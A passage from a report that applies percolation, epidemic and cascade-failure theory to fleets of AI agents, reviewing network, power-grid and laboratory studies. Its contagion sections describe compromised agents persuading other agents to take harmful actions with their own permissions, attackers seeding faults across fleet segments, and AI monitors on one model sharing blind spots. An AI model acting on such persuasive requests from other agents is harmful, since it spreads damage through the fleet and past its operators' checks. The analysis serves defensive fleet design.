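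Random failures can produce two abrupt drops. Kfir-Cohen, Ben Porath and colleagues (2026), in *Two phase transitions in modular multiplex networks*, gave each node two separate sets of links and counted it as working only if it belonged to the largest cluster in both. When the modules were arranged on a grid, they separated continuously and later collapsed abruptly. When each module was linked to randomly chosen modules instead of its neighbours, both transitions were abrupt. Shekhtman and Havlin's single large network breaks up in stages only when failures follow the top-down order, but other networks can break up in stages without it.

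*Percolation in the Stochastic Block Model* (Pieleanu, Laber and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple threshold for small groups. Let T be the number of nodes, including itself, that a random node can reach using only links inside its group. If nodes have on average k_out links to other groups, a giant component appears when k_out times the mean of T reaches 1. At that point, the connected piece of a group that contains a random node has on average one link to other groups. The threshold matches the paper's simulations when links between groups are sparse, but it becomes unreliable when those links are more numerous and correlated.

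A very large fleet might consist of nine-agent groups, with every agent linked to all the others in its group and to an average of 0.25 agents in other groups. If a fraction p of the agents survives, a survivor can reach on average 1 + 8p agents in its group, counting itself, and each outside link leads to a survivor with probability p. The threshold is then where 0.25p(1 + 8p) = 1, or p of about 0.65. The groups would therefore lose contact with one another after about 35 percent of the agents had failed, though the survivors within each group would still be connected. The ordinary random-graph formula, with a mean degree of 8.25, would put the threshold at 88 percent of agents failed.

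### Other networks called hierarchical

Several other percolation results concern different kinds of "hierarchical" networks. Boettcher, Singh and Ziff (2011), in *Ordinary Percolation with Discontinuous Transitions*, studied a network that starts as two nodes joined by one link and grows by a fixed rule. At each step, two copies of the current network join end to end, and a new long-range link connects the outer ends. The result is a line of nodes with a hierarchy of shortcuts and about four links per node on average.

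Each link is present with probability p, independently of the others. Let T_n be the chance that a path connects the two ends after n steps. The ends of the next network are connected if its new long-range link is present or if both copies have a path, so

T_(n+1) = p + (1 − p) T_n².

For very large networks, T approaches p/(1 − p) when p is below 1/2 and equals 1 when p is 1/2 or more. At p = 1/2, the largest cluster jumps from a vanishing share of the nodes to about 61 percent.

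This jump resembles Shekhtman and Havlin's only when plotted. In Boettcher and colleagues' model, the failures affect links instead of nodes, they occur in random order, and there is only one jump however many levels the network has. Below that jump, no cluster holds a fixed share of the nodes, whereas Shekhtman and Havlin's jumps leave large modules intact. The result also depends on an exact wiring pattern that an agent fleet is unlikely to have.

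Dawson and Gorostiza, in *Percolation in a Hierarchical Random Graph*, study a structure much closer to modules within modules. In their infinite graph, N nodes form a level-1 group, N of those groups form a level-2 group of N² nodes, and so on. The distance between two nodes is the level of the smallest group that contains both, and nodes at distance k are linked with probability c_k/N^(2k−1). For large N, a group at level k−1 therefore averages about c_k links to the other groups in the same level-k group, however many nodes it contains.

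Dawson and Gorostiza ask whether a given node has a positive chance of being connected to nodes at arbitrarily large distances. If the c_k grow without limit and the first two are large enough, this chance is positive exactly when the sum of e^(−c_k) over all k is finite. For example, if c_k = a log k for large k, the chance is positive only if a is above 1. These long-range connections run through giant components of giant components, where the largest cluster in each small group joins with others like it to form the largest cluster of the next larger group, and so on.

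Dawson and Gorostiza's theorem concerns whether the levels connect at all in a graph where no nodes fail, so it gives no cutoffs or sequence of splits. Their graph also has far fewer bridging nodes than Shekhtman and Havlin's model, where these nodes are a fixed share of the network and a larger module therefore has more of them. In Dawson and Gorostiza's graph, only a handful of nodes connect even a huge group to its neighbours, as a few supervisors might in an agent fleet, and losing those few would cut the group off.

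## Theory of contagion and shared shocks in agent fleets

Cutting a group off from the rest of a fleet does damage when the group needs something from outside, but it also protects the group from faults that start elsewhere. In the 55-agent example, losing the orchestrator shrinks the largest cluster from 55 agents to nine, an 84 percent loss in percolation terms. If a worker has just passed a false statement to its group, losing the orchestrator also confines the error to nine agents, unless a shared file or service spreads it further.

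Staged breakup looks like a defence against contagion. In the worked example of a network made of halves and quarters, removing about 14 percent of the nodes from the top down shrinks the largest cluster from 96 percent of the nodes to 21 percent. If a fault crosses every link it meets, the size of the largest cluster is also the size of the largest outbreak possible from one starting point. An operator could get the same protection without deleting any agents by making the bridging agents immune to the fault.

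### Segmentation in a fleet without tiers

In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026) of the US Federal Reserve System apply the random-graph theory to agents, treating a fleet roughly as a bank supervisor treats a group of banks. If the mean degree is c and the transmission probability is q, an agent that becomes faulty early in an outbreak makes about cq others faulty. This number is the *branching ratio*. When it exceeds 1, an outbreak can reach the *affected share* S, given by the random-graph formula with cq in place of c.

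At cq = 2, S is 0.80. A fault that starts in a randomly chosen agent then has an 80 percent chance of spreading to 80 percent of the fleet, and otherwise it dies out after reaching a few agents. The average fault therefore reaches S², or 64 percent of the fleet.

Suppose the operator cuts the fleet into m isolated parts of equal size. An outbreak from one starting point cannot leave its part, so it reaches at most S/m of the fleet. With m = 4, the limit falls from 0.80 to 0.20. Nagaraj and Lee simulated fleets of 4,000 agents and got 0.40, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05 for two, four, eight and sixteen parts, as the formula predicts. In a connectivity model, the cut into four would count as the loss of three quarters of the functional cluster.

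The calculation assumes that agents keep as many links as before, all within their own part. The fault is then as likely to take hold as before but can spread to fewer agents. If the operator instead deleted the links between four parts of a random graph, each agent would lose three quarters of its links, the branching ratio would fall to 0.5, and no large outbreak could happen. In a fleet that already consists of modules, most links are internal, so cutting the others hardly changes the branching ratio, and 0.20 is the more realistic figure.

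The operator can also lower q. With four links per agent, reducing q from one half to one quarter lowers the branching ratio to 1. Nagaraj and Lee suggest doing this by running different models, since an exploit written for one model often fails on another.

The S/m limit applies to each starting point separately. An attacker who plants the fault in two of the four parts can reach 40 percent of the fleet, and one who plants it in all four can reach 80 percent, the same as in an undivided fleet. Nagaraj and Lee conclude that the parts also need separate credentials and suppliers. If one stolen password opens all four parts, cutting the links between them does little to stop a capable attacker.

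### Messages as a second route

A compromised agent with no technical access to another agent may still be able to send it a persuasive request. If the recipient complies, it takes the harmful action with its own permissions. Nagaraj and Lee model these requests as a second random graph. If each agent can message c′ others on average, and a recipient acts on a harmful request with probability a, the message layer has a branching ratio of c′a.

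If an agent affected by either route spreads the fault by both, the technical and message ratios add. A technical ratio of 0.8 is safe on its own, but adding a message ratio of 0.4 brings the total to 1.2, and an outbreak can then reach 31 percent of the fleet.

Segmentation is considerably weaker when messages can still cross between the parts. If the operator cuts only the technical links between the four parts, and the message layer has a ratio of 1.5, messages alone can carry an outbreak to 58 percent of the fleet, however many parts there are. The total is at least that high because the technical links inside each part still work. If those links keep a ratio of 2, each early faulty agent produces 3.5 others, and the outbreak reaches about 97 percent of the fleet. This follows from Franchi and Newman's result that, for equal groups, the size of the giant component depends only on the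 total mean degree. Even a message ratio of 0.1 would be enough to join the four parts of a very large fleet, bringing the affected share back up from 20 percent to about 82 percent.

The ratios might not add in practice. An agent persuaded to take a harmful action may pass on the request but not the technical compromise. A large outbreak then requires one of the two ratios to exceed 1 alone, so the combination of 0.8 and 0.4 would not cause one, even though the sum is above 1. Nagaraj and Lee expect that persuaded agents usually spread both, because the harmful action is often to write something into files that other agents read. They also treat the two layers as independent, although agents that share tools are probably the ones that talk to each other. They leave open whether this overlap would raise or lower the threshold.

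### Faults in a shared model

Nagaraj and Lee treat a fault in the agents' shared model as a common shock, and write the harm each agent does in an episode as the sum of its own errors and the shock's effect. In a large fleet, the agents' own errors average out to a steady level, but the shock affects every agent in the same episode, so averaging over more agents does not reduce it.

Their measure of risk is expected shortfall, the mean harm in the worst share t of episodes. If a shock with probability s adds harm M to every agent, and an agent's own errors cause harm μ on average, the expected shortfall of the fleet's average harm approaches

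Ms/t + μ

as the fleet grows, provided that s is no larger than t. In their example, the shock occurs in 3 percent of episodes and adds 1 unit of harm, and an agent's own errors add 0.15. The mean harm is 0.18. The worst 5 percent of episodes include all those with a shock, where harm is 1.15, and some without one, where it is 0.15, which gives an average of 0.75. A simulated fleet of 2,048 agents came out at 0.752. Without the shock, the figure would fall towards 0.15 as the fleet grew.

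This is a common-cause failure, not percolation. The excess over the mean rises in proportion to s, so there is no threshold. Cutting links between agents has no effect, because the formula contains neither c nor q.

Limiting how many agents one fault can hit does help. If a model update goes to a quarter of the agents first and the operator catches the fault before releasing it to the rest, the figure in the example falls from 0.75 to 0.30. Spreading the agents evenly over four models that fail independently, each in 3 percent of episodes, lowers it to about 0.43, although some part of the fleet then fails in 11 percent of episodes. The true benefit would be smaller because different models share some blind spots. For irreversible harm, Nagaraj and Lee derive a similar floor that falls only if the operator removes the dangerous permission or exposes fewer agents. Review does not lower this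 floor because they assume that review always comes too late.

Giving agents different models may not prevent jumps in harm across a fleet if the agents imitate one another. Nagaraj and Lee consider a fleet with no shared model and no shared shock, in which each agent adds a fraction λ of the other agents' average harm to its own. The fleet's average harm is then μ/(1 − λ), where μ is the average without imitation. If λ rises from 0.1 to 0.6 in the 3 percent of episodes that are stressful, average harm in those episodes jumps from 0.17 to 0.38, and adding agents does not reduce this jump. They call the rise in λ under stress a conjecture, and no experiment has tested it.

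A shared fault can also start contagion in many places at once. If it first strikes a share g of the agents, at scattered points in the fleet, and then spreads with branching ratio β, the final share x solves

x = 1 − (1 − g)e^(−βx).

With g = 0.05 and β = 0.8, x is about 0.17. A fault that starts in 5 percent of agents could therefore more than triple, even in a fleet that passes the test for contagion from a single starting point. Segmentation would not help either, since the fault starts in every part. An operator who sees only fleet-wide totals could hardly tell this mix of shared shock and contagion from a larger shared shock. To tell the two apart, Nagaraj and Lee recommend deliberately varying which agents can contact each other.

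Nagaraj and Lee describe their paper as preliminary and all their parameters as illustrative. Their simulations confirm that they solved the equations correctly, but use no data from real fleets. The contagion results also assume that each link transmits independently, and the random graphs have no tiers. In a real fleet, an agent probably affects its own team much more often than other teams. The relevant theory for that case comes from epidemiology.

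### Contagion between modules

Ball, Mollison and Scalia-Tomba (1997), in *Epidemics with Two Levels of Mixing*, study a population divided into equal groups, such as households or schools. People infect members of their own group at one rate and everyone else at a much lower rate. An outbreak can become large only if

R* = μ_L R_G

is above 1. R_G is the average number of people an infected person infects through contacts with the population at large. μ_L is the average number who catch the disease, including the first case, when an outbreak spreads only inside one group. R* is therefore a branching ratio for whole groups, the average number of new groups that one group's outbreak infects.

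If the internal branching ratio is below 1, μ_L is small. At a ratio of 0.6, it is about 2.5 regardless of group size. If the ratio is above 1, an outbreak takes hold with probability z and then reaches a share z of the group, where z solves the same equation as S. In a group of n people, μ_L is therefore about nz², which grows with group size.

Suppose a fleet has many modules of 50 agents each and an internal branching ratio of 2. These numbers are invented, and the formula is approximate for groups this small. Here z is 0.80, so a fault that starts in a random agent affects an average of 50 × 0.80², or about 32, agents in its module. If each affected agent passes 0.01 faults to other modules on average, one module's outbreak causes about 0.3 new ones, and the fault dies out after one or two modules. At 0.05 faults per agent, each outbreak causes about 1.6 new ones, and the fault can spread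 through the fleet.

| Faults exported per affected agent | New modules per affected module | Share of the fleet that a large outbreak reaches |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.3 | no large outbreak |
| 0.03 | 0.95 | no large outbreak |
| 0.05 | 1.6 | 0.51 |
| 0.10 | 3.2 | 0.76 |

The threshold is about one exported fault for every 32 affected agents. Counting per agent would make it hard to see how close a fleet is to this threshold, because going from 0.01 to 0.05 exported faults per agent crosses it but raises an agent's total branching ratio only from 2.01 to 2.05. In a fleet without modules, the affected share would be about 0.8 at either ratio.

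The size of the modules matters as much as the number of exported faults. With 100 agents per module, the threshold falls to about one exported fault for every 64 affected agents. In the model from *Epidemic outbreaks on structured populations* (Vazquez, 2014), an epidemic spreads from community to community if the share of people who belong to two communities, called bridges, multiplied by the average outbreak size inside one community, is above 1. For modules of 50 agents with an internal ratio of 2, the threshold is again about one agent in 32, or between one and two bridging agents per module.

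Ball and colleagues also compare two ways to use a limited supply of vaccine in a population with groups of 1,000, an internal ratio of 3 and an R_G of 1. Before vaccination, R* is about 900. Vaccinating everyone in 80 percent of the groups lowers it to 180. Vaccinating 80 percent of the people in every group lowers it to 0.5, because the internal ratio falls to 0.6 and outbreaks inside groups stay small. The second strategy fails, however, if coverage is 50 percent in even 1 percent of the groups.

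The equivalent for agents would be a check that stops an agent from accepting a fault. In the 50-agent modules with 0.05 exported faults, protecting 30 percent of the agents in every module would lower R* from 1.6 to roughly 0.4. Protecting all the agents in 30 percent of the modules would lower it only to 1.1, still above the threshold.

All these figures assume that an exported fault is equally likely to reach any agent in the fleet. *Threshold behaviour and final outcome of an epidemic on a random network* (2008) instead restricts contacts between households to the links of a random graph, which is closer to a fleet where each agent interacts with a fixed set of others. If a few agents handle most of the traffic between modules, the average number of exported faults would measure the risk poorly.

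### More tiers and overlapping groups

Ball and colleagues see no difficulty in principle in adding a third level. Suppose 20 of the 50-agent modules form a division of 1,000 agents, and affected agents export 0.05 faults each to other modules in their division. A large outbreak then reaches about half the division, and the average outbreak affects roughly 260 agents (1,000 × 0.51²). The fault can spread between divisions only if affected agents also export more than about 0.004 faults each to other divisions. At 0.002, it would spread between modules but usually stay within the division. Contagion therefore has its own kind of stages, with a stricter limit on exported faults at each higher tier.

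Simulations suggest that these stages would be hard to see in a record of outbreak sizes. *Multiscale, resurgent epidemics in a hierarchical metapopulation model* (Watts, Muhamad and colleagues, 2005) describes simulations of 102,400 people in groups of 100, with the groups nested in fours through five levels. People caught the disease only from members of their current group, but they sometimes moved to another group, more often a nearby one. Outbreaks stayed local if fewer than about one infected person left a group on average. Above that number, outbreaks came in all sizes and did not cluster around the size of the groups at each level. A population of the same size without groups produced only very small and very large outbreaks.

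In the model by Watts and colleagues, an outbreak's final size depended mostly on a few chance moves by infected people. Raising the number of people one case infects from 3 to 12 hardly changed the distribution of outbreak sizes. Many outbreaks also died down and flared up again when the disease reached a new part of the population. Watts and colleagues point to similar patterns in Icelandic records of measles and whooping cough and in the 2003 SARS epidemic. In a fleet, a copied file or a reassigned agent could carry a fault between modules as an infected traveller carries disease between places, and a fall in new errors might only mean that the fault had not yet reached the next module.

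Watts and colleagues also found that outbreak size was much more sensitive to how far people travelled than to how often. This suggests that keeping files and messages from reaching distant parts of a fleet matters more than reducing their number.

Groups in a fleet may also overlap instead of nesting, as when the users of one tool come from several teams. *Stochastic SIR epidemics in a population with households and schools* (Ouboter, Meester and Trapman, 2015) compares a population where all members of a household attend the same school with one where household and school are unrelated. If all households are the same size and all schools are too, the disease spreads more easily in the second population, because each household links several schools. Giving each team its own tools should therefore contain faults better than sharing tools across teams.

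This can fail when group sizes vary a lot. In one of Ouboter and colleagues' counterexamples, each school consists of a single household, and a few households are very large. Household contacts and school contacts each give members of a large household a branching ratio of about 2/3. When the same people share both, the ratios add to 4/3, which is above the threshold. If the largest team in a fleet also has its own heavily used tool, nesting could worsen contagion there.

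### Staged contagion and staged breakup

Shekhtman and Havlin's network breaks up in stages because the nodes bridging its modules fail first, whereas contagion spreads between modules through bridging nodes that still work. If every link transmits with the same probability, contagion also doesn't follow the top-down order in which their nodes fail. It is closer to random failure, under which a very large nested network has only one threshold.

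In the worked example of staged breakup, nodes have on average 6 links inside their quarter and 0.15 outside it. If a fault crosses one link in three, the internal branching ratio is 2 and each affected node exports an average of 0.05 faults, as in the third row of the table above. A fleet with these values and modules of 50 agents is not far above the threshold. But in a million-node network made of four quarters, an outbreak in one quarter would export about 10,000 faults, almost certainly reach the other three, and affect about 81 percent of all nodes. Very large modules therefore make the stages of a breakup sharp but remove the stages of contagion, which need modules with only a few outside links each.

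The direction of spread also usually differs. Staged breakup starts with the top-level links and works down, whereas a fault that starts with a worker spreads first within its own module and then up. In a chain of command, a fault can also start at the top. If faults in the 55-agent fleet travel only between the orchestrator, the supervisors and their workers, and cross each link with probability one half, a fault that starts with a worker affects between six and seven agents on average, including the starting agent. A fault that starts with the orchestrator affects an average of 16, counted the same way.

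Extra bridging nodes protect against breakup but also give faults more ways out of a module. Checking what passes between modules avoids this trade-off. If checks stop four out of five faults on the outside links of the 50-agent modules, exported faults fall from 0.05 to 0.01 per affected agent and R* falls from 1.6 to 0.3, while the links still carry normal work. However, the checks must not all have the same weakness. Nagaraj and Lee show that AI monitors built on one model share its blind spots, and that adding more of them cannot reduce the resulting error below a fixed level.

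## Tests of percolation models on infrastructure and in the laboratory

Power grids were the leading example in the theory of interdependent networks, and engineers have simulated them in far more detail than anyone has simulated agent fleets. Comparing percolation models of grids with these detailed simulations gives an idea of how much accuracy a model loses when it includes a system's links but not its physics.

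### Connectivity and blackout size

Hines, Cotilla-Sanchez and Blumsack (2010), in *Do topological models provide good information about electricity infrastructure vulnerability?*, studied 40 regions of the grid that serves eastern North America, with 336 to 1,473 nodes each, and a standard 300-node test grid. They removed up to ten nodes from each, either at random or by one of four attack strategies, such as removing the nodes that carry the most power first. One of their damage measures, connectivity loss, is the average share of generators that a node can no longer reach, calculated from the links alone. They compared it with blackout size, the share of demand left without power in a simulated cascade. After each failure, the simulation recalculated the flow on every line, disconnected lines that stayed overloaded, and cut demand where supply fell short.

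Removing ten random nodes, about 1.4 percent of an average region, caused an average blackout of 20 percent. Removing the ten nodes that carried the most power caused a 72 percent blackout, and removing the ten that carried the least caused a 5 percent blackout.

Averaged over many runs, connectivity loss correctly reflected that targeted attacks do more damage than random failures, but it predicted blackout size poorly in individual runs. Its correlation with blackout size was 0.48 over all runs and 0.21 for random failures, so it accounted for about 23 and 4 percent of the variation. Many disturbances with a connectivity loss below 10 percent led to very large blackouts. Removing the nodes with the most links was the attack that caused the greatest connectivity loss, while removing those with the most power flowing through them caused the largest blackouts.

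Connectivity loss differs from the functional cluster of percolation theory, but both depend only on which nodes can reach which. Hines and colleagues compared one model with another, not with recorded blackouts, and they acknowledge that their simulation also simplifies the grid. Even so, a measure that explains 4 percent of the variation in a more physical model is unlikely to predict real blackouts well. Tasks in an agent fleet play a role similar to power in a grid. Two agents with the same number of links can handle very different amounts of work, and a map of the links would not show that difference.

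### Overload and spare capacity

Motter and Lai (2002) added load to a network model in *Cascade-based attacks on complex networks*. Every pair of nodes exchanges one unit of traffic along the shortest path between them, and a node's initial load L is the number of these paths that pass through it. Each node can handle a load of (1 + α)L, where α is its spare capacity as a fraction of L. When a node fails, traffic moves to new shortest paths. Any node whose load now exceeds its capacity also fails, and the process repeats.

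In networks of about 5,000 nodes with a few large hubs, one random failure did very little damage on average. With 20 percent spare capacity, removing one node with a very high load affected more than 60 percent of the network. When every node had three links, there was no cascade even with 5 percent spare capacity. Motter and Lai also ran the model on a map of the western US grid, with 4,941 nodes. Removing one high-load node cut the largest component to less than half its size, even when every node could carry twice its normal load. Removing a node with many links caused no such cascade.

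This fits Hines and colleagues' finding that losing the busiest nodes does the most damage, although electricity flows along all parallel routes, not just the shortest. But a model that includes load can still predict badly. Hines and colleagues cite another simplified cascade model, which moves a failed node's load only to its neighbours and predicted that attacks on low-traffic nodes could be especially damaging. In their own simulation, those attacks did the least damage. *Nonlocal effects and counter measures in cascading failures* (2015) applies Motter and Lai's rule to links and also finds that overloads spread nonlocally.

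In the 55-agent fleet, all traffic between groups goes through the orchestrator. If it fails, that traffic stops and doesn't overload other agents, because it has no other path. Losing a supervisor can overload the others if the orchestrator can reassign its work. With 30 percent spare capacity, the fleet would survive losing one of its six supervisors, which would give each of the others 20 percent more work. A second loss would raise that to 50 percent and overload the remaining four at once. This assumes that an overloaded supervisor fails instead of just slowing down. The result depends on spare capacity and the rule for reassigning work, and the links among the workers do not matter.

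### An optimal amount of coupling

Connections to another network can also relieve overload. Brummitt, D'Souza and Leicht (2011), in *Suppressing cascades of load in interdependent networks*, studied this with a sandpile model, in which units of load land on random nodes one at a time. When a node's load reaches its number of links, it topples and passes one unit to each neighbour, which may topple in turn. A small fraction of the load disappears on the way, so the system never fills up.

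"Suppressing cascades of load in interdependent networks" reports simulations of two networks of 2,000 nodes, in which each node had three links within its own network and, with probability p, one link to the other. As p rose from 0.001 to about 0.075, the chance that a cascade would overload more than half of a given network fell by 70 percent, because the neighbouring network absorbed some of the load. Beyond 0.075 the chance rose again, because more load came in from the neighbour and load that a network had passed on could return more easily.

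The best amount of coupling for one network was not the best for the combined system. The largest cascades in the combined system grew as the coupling, p, increased, mainly because each new link raised the capacity of two nodes and so let more load build up. When Brummitt and colleagues replaced internal links with external ones, which left capacity unchanged, the largest cascades did not grow significantly. The best p also depended on the size of cascade to be avoided, since small cascades were rarest with no coupling. When one network had four internal links per node and the other had three, the best p was about 0.3 for the denser network and about 0.05 for the sparser one.

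Brummitt and colleagues also used maps of two real grids in the southeastern United States, with 439 and 504 nodes and only eight links between them. In their model, increasing the number of links from zero to eight and then to sixteen made large cascades in one of the grids smaller. The model does not include the laws of electricity, so this result is weak evidence about those grids.

Applied to a fleet, the model's result would mean letting a few agents in each team pass excess work to another team. The figure of 0.075 should not carry over, because it comes from networks of thousands of nodes in which a node's capacity equals its number of links, and an agent does not gain capacity by gaining contacts. The danger to the combined system may therefore be smaller in a fleet, but excess work can still come back to the team that passed it on.

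### Why the failure rule changes the answer

Korkali, Veneman and colleagues (2017), in *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependence*, directly tested the coupled percolation model of Buldyrev and colleagues. They used a model of the Polish grid with 2,383 nodes and 2,886 lines. Because grid operators build communication networks along the same routes as the power lines, the team modeled the communication network as a copy of the grid with 10 percent of its links randomly rewired. They then coupled a share q of the nodes to their counterparts, made 5 percent of nodes fail at random, and ran each case 1,000 times. They counted a run as a success if more than half the network's nodes stayed in the largest component or, in the power models, if the network still met at least half of demand.

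In the percolation model, robustness fell steadily as q rose. Korkali and colleagues compared this model with three "smart grid" models that calculate power flows and include a control centre. Every simulated minute, the centre collects measurements from the nodes it can reach and calculates the smallest cuts in demand and generation that would relieve overloaded lines. A power node that loses its communication link normally keeps running under local control, but the centre can no longer monitor or adjust it.

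The three models differ in how failures cross between the networks. In the Ideal model, communication nodes never lose power. In the Intermediate model, a communication node fails with a probability equal to the share of local demand that has lost power, which represents backup batteries under strain. In both models, robustness rose steadily with q. In the Vulnerable model, generators and loads also shut down immediately when their communication node fails. Robustness then fell with q, as percolation theory predicts.

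| Model | Rule for spreading failure | Effect of more coupling |
|---|---|---|
| Coupled percolation | A node fails if its partner fails or if it leaves the largest cluster | Harmful |
| Vulnerable smart grid | A power node shuts down if its communication node fails | Harmful |
| Intermediate smart grid | A power node loses only remote control, and communication may lose power | Helpful |
| Ideal smart grid | A power node loses only remote control, and communication keeps its power | Helpful |
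| Sandpile | A node that reaches its limit passes load to its neighbours | Helpful to one network up to a point, then harmful |

The networks in the first four rows have the same links. Failures spread through the coupling in all of these models except the Ideal one. In the smart grid models, the coupling also carries the commands that stop failures, so it helps if those commands prevent more failures than the coupling spreads. The percolation model leaves out the commands, so coupling can only do harm in that model.

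Korkali and colleagues consider the Vulnerable model unrealistic because engineers design grids to prevent the kind of failure it describes. They also point to the Italian blackout of 2003, where communication failures reportedly delayed the recovery. The percolation model instead implies that such failures make a blackout spread further. Their results come from simulation too, and they warn that a particular grid would behave differently.

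*Cascading Failures in Complex Networks* notes that coupling makes a smart grid more robust if a power station keeps running when its control unit fails, and less robust if the station shuts down. Network theorists have largely accepted this distinction. The review adds that most work on interdependent networks relies heavily on structure, although a system's function can depend on its dynamics.

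Topology had some predictive value in these tests. Korkali and colleagues also compared five network structures of the same size, using a simple contagion model and a power-flow model without communication. Both models ranked the structures in nearly the same order, with hub-dominated networks the most robust and the grid and the lattice the least. But the power-flow model produced larger differences between the structures and a more gradual collapse.

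The operator of an agent fleet may be able to choose the rule. If a monitor agent can pause faulty workers, and workers stop whenever they cannot reach it, the monitor's failure stops all of them, as in the Vulnerable model. If they continue without supervision, the fleet is closer to the Ideal model, but a faulty worker may do damage that nobody sees. An operator worried about harmful actions could reasonably choose the stricter rule and accept more outages.

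### Real networks under an assumed rule

Radicchi (2015), in *Percolation in real interdependent networks*, kept the rule that a node must be connected through both networks, but replaced the random graphs with maps of real networks. The functional cluster shrank smoothly as nodes failed when the networks were different types of interaction between human proteins, or different types of synapse in the nervous system of the worm *C. elegans*. The cluster collapsed abruptly, though by less than in a pair of random graphs, when the networks were the US domestic routes of any two of Delta, American and United in January 2014.

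Radicchi attributes the difference to the links that both networks share. A shared link connects the same two nodes in both networks, so it can hold a small cluster together without other links. To test this, he started with two identical networks and swapped the labels of a growing share of nodes in one of them. The collapse changed from smooth to abrupt as the shared links disappeared. Radicchi concludes that the position of shared links matters more than their number. They made up less than 10 percent of the links in five of the six biological pairs. In the airline networks, the shared routes connect all the major airports.

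This is good evidence that abrupt collapse does not require random graphs or infinite size. It is little evidence that real systems follow the strict dependency rule, because an airport that loses its United flights can still serve Delta passengers. The result suggests checking whether agents in a fleet that exchange messages also share routes in the underlying network. If the most important agents do, a collapse should be milder than the random-graph formula predicts, even under the strict rule.

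### Experiments with heat as the dependency

The strongest evidence for the theory comes from materials in which heat makes one element depend on another. Bonamassa, Gross and colleagues built two grids of a disordered superconductor (*Interdependent Superconducting Networks*, 2022; final version 2023). A superconductor carries current without resistance below a critical temperature, which was about 3 kelvin in this material. Because of the disorder, different segments lose their superconductivity at slightly different temperatures. As a single grid warms, segments fail in scattered places and its resistance rises gradually, much as a single network gradually loses its giant component.

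The researchers then stacked the grids with a thin film between them that conducts heat but not electricity. A failed segment heats the segment above or below it, which may fail too. Current in that second layer then moves to other segments, some of which fail and heat the first layer. When currents of about 15 microamps or more flowed through both layers, the two lost superconductivity abruptly and together. They regained it at a lower temperature than the one at which they had lost it.

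Sallem, Yadid and colleagues (2025), in *From Interdependent Networks to Two-Interactions Physical Systems*, found the same behaviour in a single layer at higher currents, because heat also travels between segments of the same grid. They then varied the strength of the dependency by using either glass or silicon beneath the grid. Glass keeps far more heat in the grid than silicon. At 100 microamps, the grid on glass changed abruptly while the one on silicon changed gradually, and at 170 microamps both changed abruptly. This is close to a controlled test of the mechanism, because the pattern of links was the same and the main difference was how strongly one failure promoted others.

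The resistance also behaved as predicted near the critical point, staying almost constant for tens or hundreds of seconds before it jumped. *Physical Realizations of Interdependent Networks* explains that each failure during this plateau causes one more on average, so the cascade neither dies out nor grows quickly. The plateau in the coupled random graphs described earlier has the same cause.

Gotesdyner, Wasserman and colleagues (2026), in *Interdependent-Network Criticality without a Second Network*, measured a much longer plateau in a lattice of vanadium dioxide, which changes from an insulator to a metal as it warms. The change was smooth at low voltage and abrupt above about 5.5 volts. Near the critical temperature, the plateau could last thousands of seconds before the lattice collapsed. The estimated branching ratio of the switching rose above 1 long before the collapse. The lattice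 later collapsed in every run where this happened, and did not collapse during the measurement in runs where the ratio stayed below 1.

An operator could in principle use the same quantity as an early warning. Gotesdyner and colleagues had to estimate it indirectly because they could not tell which switch had triggered which. Agent logs that record which message led to which action might allow a more direct count, although the estimate would be noisy because a fleet has far fewer elements.

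The vanadium dioxide experiment also illustrates how the same links can give opposite results. At constant voltage, a segment that turns metallic draws more current and heats the lattice, which pushes other segments to switch. At constant current, the segment produces less heat, so the feedback disappears. The simulation that reproduced the experiment gave all segments one shared temperature. The sudden jump therefore required only strong enough feedback through something shared, not a particular pattern of links for heat to follow. A fleet could have a similar feedback if failing agents retry their requests and slow down a shared service for other agents.

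Heat also does not behave exactly like the theory's dependency links. Yadid, Gross and colleagues (2026), in *The role of dependency range in thermally coupled superconducting networks*, simulated superconducting lattices while varying how far the heat spreads. The type of transition changed with this range much as Li, Bashan and colleagues had found for interdependent lattices. But heat that spreads further has a weaker effect on each segment, whereas a dependency link in the theory is equally strong at any length. Long-range coupling could therefore stabilise the superconducting state as the material warmed. An agent that spreads its requests over many interchangeable services may likewise depend only weakly on each one.

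All of these laboratory studies include authors from Bar-Ilan University, among them Shlomo Havlin, who co-developed the theory, so replication by an unconnected group would be valuable. *Multilayer network science* (2025), a review, treats the superconducting experiments as validation of the theory. The experiments confirm that abrupt collapse occurs when one element's failure physically causes others to fail. They cannot establish that failures spread this way in a power grid or an agent fleet, and the grid studies found that topology alone predicts failures poorly where flow, load or control dominates.

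### No test of the staged prediction

Searches in late 2026 found no experiment or field study that tests staged breakup in a hierarchical network. Shekhtman and Havlin compared their equations only with simulations, and Kfir-Cohen and colleagues' 2026 work on two-stage collapse is also theoretical.

The closest empirical work uses brain scans. In *Hierarchical organization of functional connectivity in the mouse brain*, the nodes are brain areas and the links are correlations between their activity. As the researchers raised the minimum correlation for a link, the network split in steps into smaller and smaller modules. At a threshold of 0.52, for example, the hippocampus separated into its left and right halves. *Organization and hierarchy of the human functional brain network* describes a similar analysis, in which the researchers removed links from weakest to strongest and the number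 of components stayed constant for long stretches. These studies confirm that real networks can have the nested structure the theory requires. In both, however, the researchers deleted links from a map of the brain, and no part of the brain itself failed.

Removing every node that bridges two halves of a network must separate them, so the splits hardly need an experiment. Whether bridging nodes fail first is untested. Shekhtman and Havlin expect this partly because such nodes carry extra load, but the overload models also give them extra capacity. In Brummitt and colleagues' sandpile model, a unit of load topples a node with k links with probability only 1/k. If an operator sizes the coordinators in a fleet for the work they handle, load alone gives little reason to expect them to fail before the workers. The operator could settle the question for a given fleet with records of which agents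 failed in past incidents, and in what order.

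## Measurements of how AI deployments are connected

Researchers have only begun to map the links between AI agents, while engineers already have detailed maps of power grids. Searches in late 2026 found no map of a whole deployment with its agents, tools, data stores and services. Several studies cover parts of a deployment, such as the files that agents edit at the same time, the trust links between agents, and the services that agents rely on.

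### Shared files in code repositories

*A Threshold Model of Fault Propagation in AI-Native Software Ecosystems* (Russo, 2026) applies percolation theory to 33,105 pull requests (proposed code changes that reviewers accept or reject) that coding agents opened in 2,731 public repositories between December 2024 and July 2025. Russo links two pull requests if they were open at the same time and modify at least one common file, and calls this relation contention. The nodes are therefore pull requests, not agents, and the data do not show how many agents wrote them.

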